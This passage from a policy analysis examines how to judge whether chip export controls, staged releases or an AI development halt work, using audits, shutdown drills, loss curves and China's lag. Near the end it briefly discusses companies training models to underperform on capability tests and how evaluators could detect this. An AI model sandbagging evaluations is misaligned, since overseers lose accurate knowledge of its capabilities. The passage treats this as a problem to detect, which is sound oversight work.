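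Export controls may leave Chinese developers with far fewer chips than they would have if anyone could sell to them, even though some chips are smuggled. Smuggling shows that people break the rule, but critics are mistaken when they conclude from it that the controls have failed.

At the third level, a lack of disasters is weak evidence, because a year without one would be likely even under a policy that most people would find appalling. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example of a legal limit, that each company keep its existential risk below 1 percent a month. If three companies ran exactly that risk, the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe would still be about 70 percent (0.99³⁶). The group itself calls the 1 percent limit "enormously high" compared with aviation, where regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

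### A test for each function

It is more useful to check whether a control performs the five functions of a halt.

| Function of a halt | Evidence that a control performs it | Evidence that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger model exists | The best scores at every leading company stop rising, including those of unreleased models | A company obeys the control and trains a record-breaking model |
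| Nobody uses a stronger model internally | Company logs show that researchers use only older models | Research speeds up with help from a model the public can't use |
| Nothing stronger to steal or distil | Hired attackers repeatedly fail to copy the weights, and suspected distillers get few answers | Stolen weights turn up, or a rival's model quickly acquires the leader's unusual abilities |
| Researchers and institutions gain time | Researchers solve safety problems from a list they wrote beforehand | The next model arrives before anyone has finished testing the last one |
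| Rivals keep to the same limit | Inspectors confirm that rivals' best models stay below it | Rivals keep advancing, even if they fall further behind |

The early signs for the fourth function are poor. The METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Extra weeks before a release help less if evaluators need more time to test each model.

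Anthropic's safety policy contains a test that can be used for the second function. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company looks for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with the increase plausibly due to AI doing the research and not to more chips. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks METR's evidence shows that the company already has.

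### The missing comparison

China's lag behind the United States can't by itself show whether export controls are working, because nobody can observe what 2026 would have been like without them. If China is four months behind, it might have been level without the controls or just as far behind. Rhodium Group's two scenarios partly address this problem, but they compare one forecast with another.

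A forecast made before a policy begins can serve as a baseline, though perhaps not a good one. In August 2026, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave even odds that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought this would probably happen in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). If a government had introduced a limit on the pace of AI development in August and judged it against the older forecast, the limit might have seemed to accelerate development.

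A sudden change in the trend can also mislead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. The apparent industry-wide change in 2024 therefore came from one company, and anyone who attributed it to a law passed that autumn would have been wrong. Nostalgebraist also suspects that Anthropic's later acceleration came from a late shift to reasoning models, not from the work of AI researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled uses a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025. That estimate therefore can't easily separate the two explanations.

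Comparing companies that a rule affects with companies it doesn't can help show whether the rule works. The November rule allows this comparison, because data centres already renting large clusters to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If the rule works, Chinese developers that depend on rented chips should lose computing power around then, while those with their own chips should not.

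Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the renters' models improved by 14 points a year on some index before the deadline and 9 points a year afterwards, while the owners' yearly improvement fell from 13 points to 12. The renters slowed by 5 points and the owners by 1. If both rates would have changed by the same amount without the rule, then the rule slowed the renters by about 4 points a year.

That is a big assumption. Renters may respond by buying chips, which would raise prices for owners too. They may also have rushed to finish their training runs before the deadline. There are only a few serious Chinese developers, so one unusually good model could change the result. Still, this would be better evidence than a single comparison between the United States and China.

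### Audits, test purchases and shutdown drills

Some questions can be answered without estimating what would have happened otherwise. A government can check whether exported chips are where they should be by having inspectors examine a random sample. If 1 percent of the chips were missing, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. If they found none missing, that would be good evidence that fewer than 1 percent had disappeared.

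One percent of a million chips is still 10,000, enough for a serious training run. The inspectors would also have to draw their sample from the manufacturer's sales records, because a dishonest owner could leave the missing chips off its own list. And the visits would have to be unannounced, or the owner might borrow chips for the day.

Test purchases could show whether cloud companies check their customers. Officials could set up a shell company with a hidden Chinese parent and try to rent 1,000 H100s. If six of 20 providers agreed, the best estimate of the failure rate would be 30 percent, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. Repeating the test every year would show whether checks were improving, but not how many real developers were getting through, since they may be better or worse at hiding than the officials.

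A shutdown drill would test whether a government could stop a training run. A regulator would order a company to stop on a day the company didn't choose, then use power readings and network traffic to measure how long it took. The regulator should also check backup sites in case the job restarted there. OpenAI's two pauses showed that a leading company can stop when it wants to. A successful drill would add evidence that it can also stop on a regulator's order, but wouldn't show what a company would do if it thought obeying would make it lose the AI race.

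All three exercises mainly test whether people follow the rules and whether the enforcement systems work. A developer could pass a chip audit with no violations found and still have trained a very dangerous model on chips it was allowed to have.

### The pace of pretraining at OpenAI

The best public data on frontier progress come from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. This loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the actual next token, given the text before it, averaged over many tokens (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

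GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a 40 percent chance (e⁻⁰·⁹¹) and the newer model 47 percent (e⁻⁰·⁷⁶). That improvement sounds small, which shows how hard it is to guess a model's abilities from its loss.

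Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 OpenAI models and found that the loss has been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling to that range from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the new rate, but roughly three to four years at the old one.

American export controls on chips were in force throughout this acceleration, and release controls also applied in June and July. Developers still built stronger models, so these controls did not perform the first function of a halt. This conclusion doesn't require an estimate of how fast OpenAI's pretraining would have progressed without the controls, because an effective halt would have stopped that progress altogether.

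OpenAI's loss is also unsurprising, because neither control restricted what the company could train in the United States. The loss doesn't show whether export controls slowed China or whether staged releases gave defenders time.

The sevenfold figure may be too high. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI began dividing text into tokens differently with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the scores would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the old rate look too slow. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape might come from how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that its test sample is small.

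If gw is right that OpenAI fixed two years of pretraining problems in early 2026, some of the acceleration came from a kind of compute overhang. This would be a warning for advocates of a short halt, because progress might speed up in a similar way when the halt ends.

Other measures show no change in trend in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, in a note of 5 December, METR hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a long answer. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas most benchmarks let a model write at length, so a large gain on one need not appear on the other.

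Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled even though compute was not growing any faster. If AI systems are doing the extra work, chip controls will slow research less than past trends suggest. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, particularly if the best new algorithms only appear in larger training runs.

### How far China is behind

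The AI Futures Project estimates that China trails the United States by four to eight months. A more direct measure, using Epoch AI's index, is the number of days between the release of each leading Chinese model and that of the first American model to score at least as high.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI score | First American model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 34 days |
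| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 204 days |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 140 days |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 159 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 days |

The last figure is uncertain because Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 a range of 154.7 to 159.7 points. The model would have been 217 days behind at the bottom of that range and 84 days behind at the top. The American models' scores are uncertain too.

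Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made a similar calculation with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by the 29 days that passed in between. A lag measured this way grows every day until somebody releases a better model. The Artificial Analysis index puts DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days behind on its release, almost four times the lag on Epoch AI's index. Both methods count only public models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

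Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models in general lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Three to five months is therefore a reasonable summary for the second half of 2026.

This lag alone doesn't show that export controls are working. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no export control keeps Amazon from buying chips. Companies can evidently fall behind for other reasons, such as starting late or keeping their best work private.

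Distillation can make the controls look weaker than they are. Kimi K3's score, for example, may partly reflect what Moonshot took from Claude Fable 5. Better algorithms and data have a similar effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with recipes and data from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold. These recipes and datasets were public, so a developer short of chips could have used them too. If the same holds for larger models, a follower can do much of its catching up without smuggling.

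If AI speeds progress at Anthropic and OpenAI more than at their Chinese competitors, the gap between them will grow, and observers may wrongly attribute this to export controls.

The first months after a policy change are also hard to interpret. The US government began to consider licences for H200 sales to China in January 2026, and the lag in the table was shorter by July than in November. It is unclear whether the sales contributed, because nobody has published how many H200s Moonshot received, if any, and a model released in July could have benefited more from distillation than from new chips.

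### Choosing a yardstick

A government could judge its controls by comparing models on benchmarks, but it would have to update the benchmarks as models improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set for the whole history of AI, because each benchmark is informative only for models from a particular period. Early models score nearly zero on a hard test and later ones nearly 100 percent on an easy test, so the gap between leader and follower can seem to vanish simply because the test has become too easy for both.

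Combining benchmarks helps, but the result still depends on which benchmarks are chosen. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found one on three of four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a programming test that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies may not have trained their models for such restricted conditions.

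Perplexity has advantages over benchmarks because it improves smoothly and has remained informative as models have got better. It also reflects gains from better pretraining methods, which a limit on training compute would miss. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, each company would promise not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

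*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of Kaplan's objection that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Epoch AI's own table has them slightly closer, at 129 and 147. Even the smaller gap, 18 points, is more than 15 months of progress at the frontier's usual rate, and a limit on loss would have missed all of it.

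Such a limit could also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could look for better training methods while they waited. The danger could then grow even if every company kept to the limit.

The scores can't yet be compared between companies either. Anthropic published its loss curve with Kaplan's reply, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of such curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. A regulator could start by comparing each company's scores with its earlier ones. To set one limit for all companies, it would need a shared secret test and a way to adjust for the different tokens they use.

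No single measure covers all five functions. Loss and a capability index, applied to unreleased models, would together measure the first fairly well. Measuring the second requires records of how companies use their models, and evidence on the third has to come from attempted thefts. To catch companies that train a model to do badly on capability tests, the AI Futures Project suggests training the model further on the tested tasks, to see whether its score jumps, and checking how the company trained it. It also suggests keeping some of the benchmarks private.

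### Results that should change minds

People who think chip controls can achieve most of what a halt would should say in advance how large an effect they expect. Rhodium Group's strict scenario would double the American lead in compute in 2027. At the rates of growth used earlier, that should add about five months to China's lag, or two and a half if Chinese developers learn of better algorithms as soon as Americans do. The range for Kimi K3's lag spans more than four months, so one model isn't enough to test the prediction. But if enforcement stays strict through 2028 and the average lag over half a dozen Chinese releases is still about four months, supporters should conclude that chips matter much less than they thought.

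Supporters of release controls should lose confidence if evaluators keep finding that companies used a model to speed up their research for months before anyone had finished testing it. More or longer delays to public releases would not outweigh that evidence, because a company can still use a model internally while its release is delayed.

Supporters of a halt should be ready to change their minds too. Stronger models would still exist, but the strongest reasons for forbidding them would be much weaker if the controls worked for two years. That would mean auditors had confirmed that companies weren't using their newest models for AI research, and hired attackers as skilled as a major power's intelligence service had failed to steal the weights. Evaluators would also have finished testing each model before its successor arrived, and China would have accepted the same limits and inspections.

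A halt could also fail to achieve its aims. Before agreeing to one, governments could hide a few training clusters to test whether one another's inspectors would find them. If inspectors kept missing them, a halt would have no clear advantage over controls that can be evaded. And if safety researchers had a year without new models and solved hardly any of the problems they had listed at the start, it would be hard to argue that they mainly needed time.
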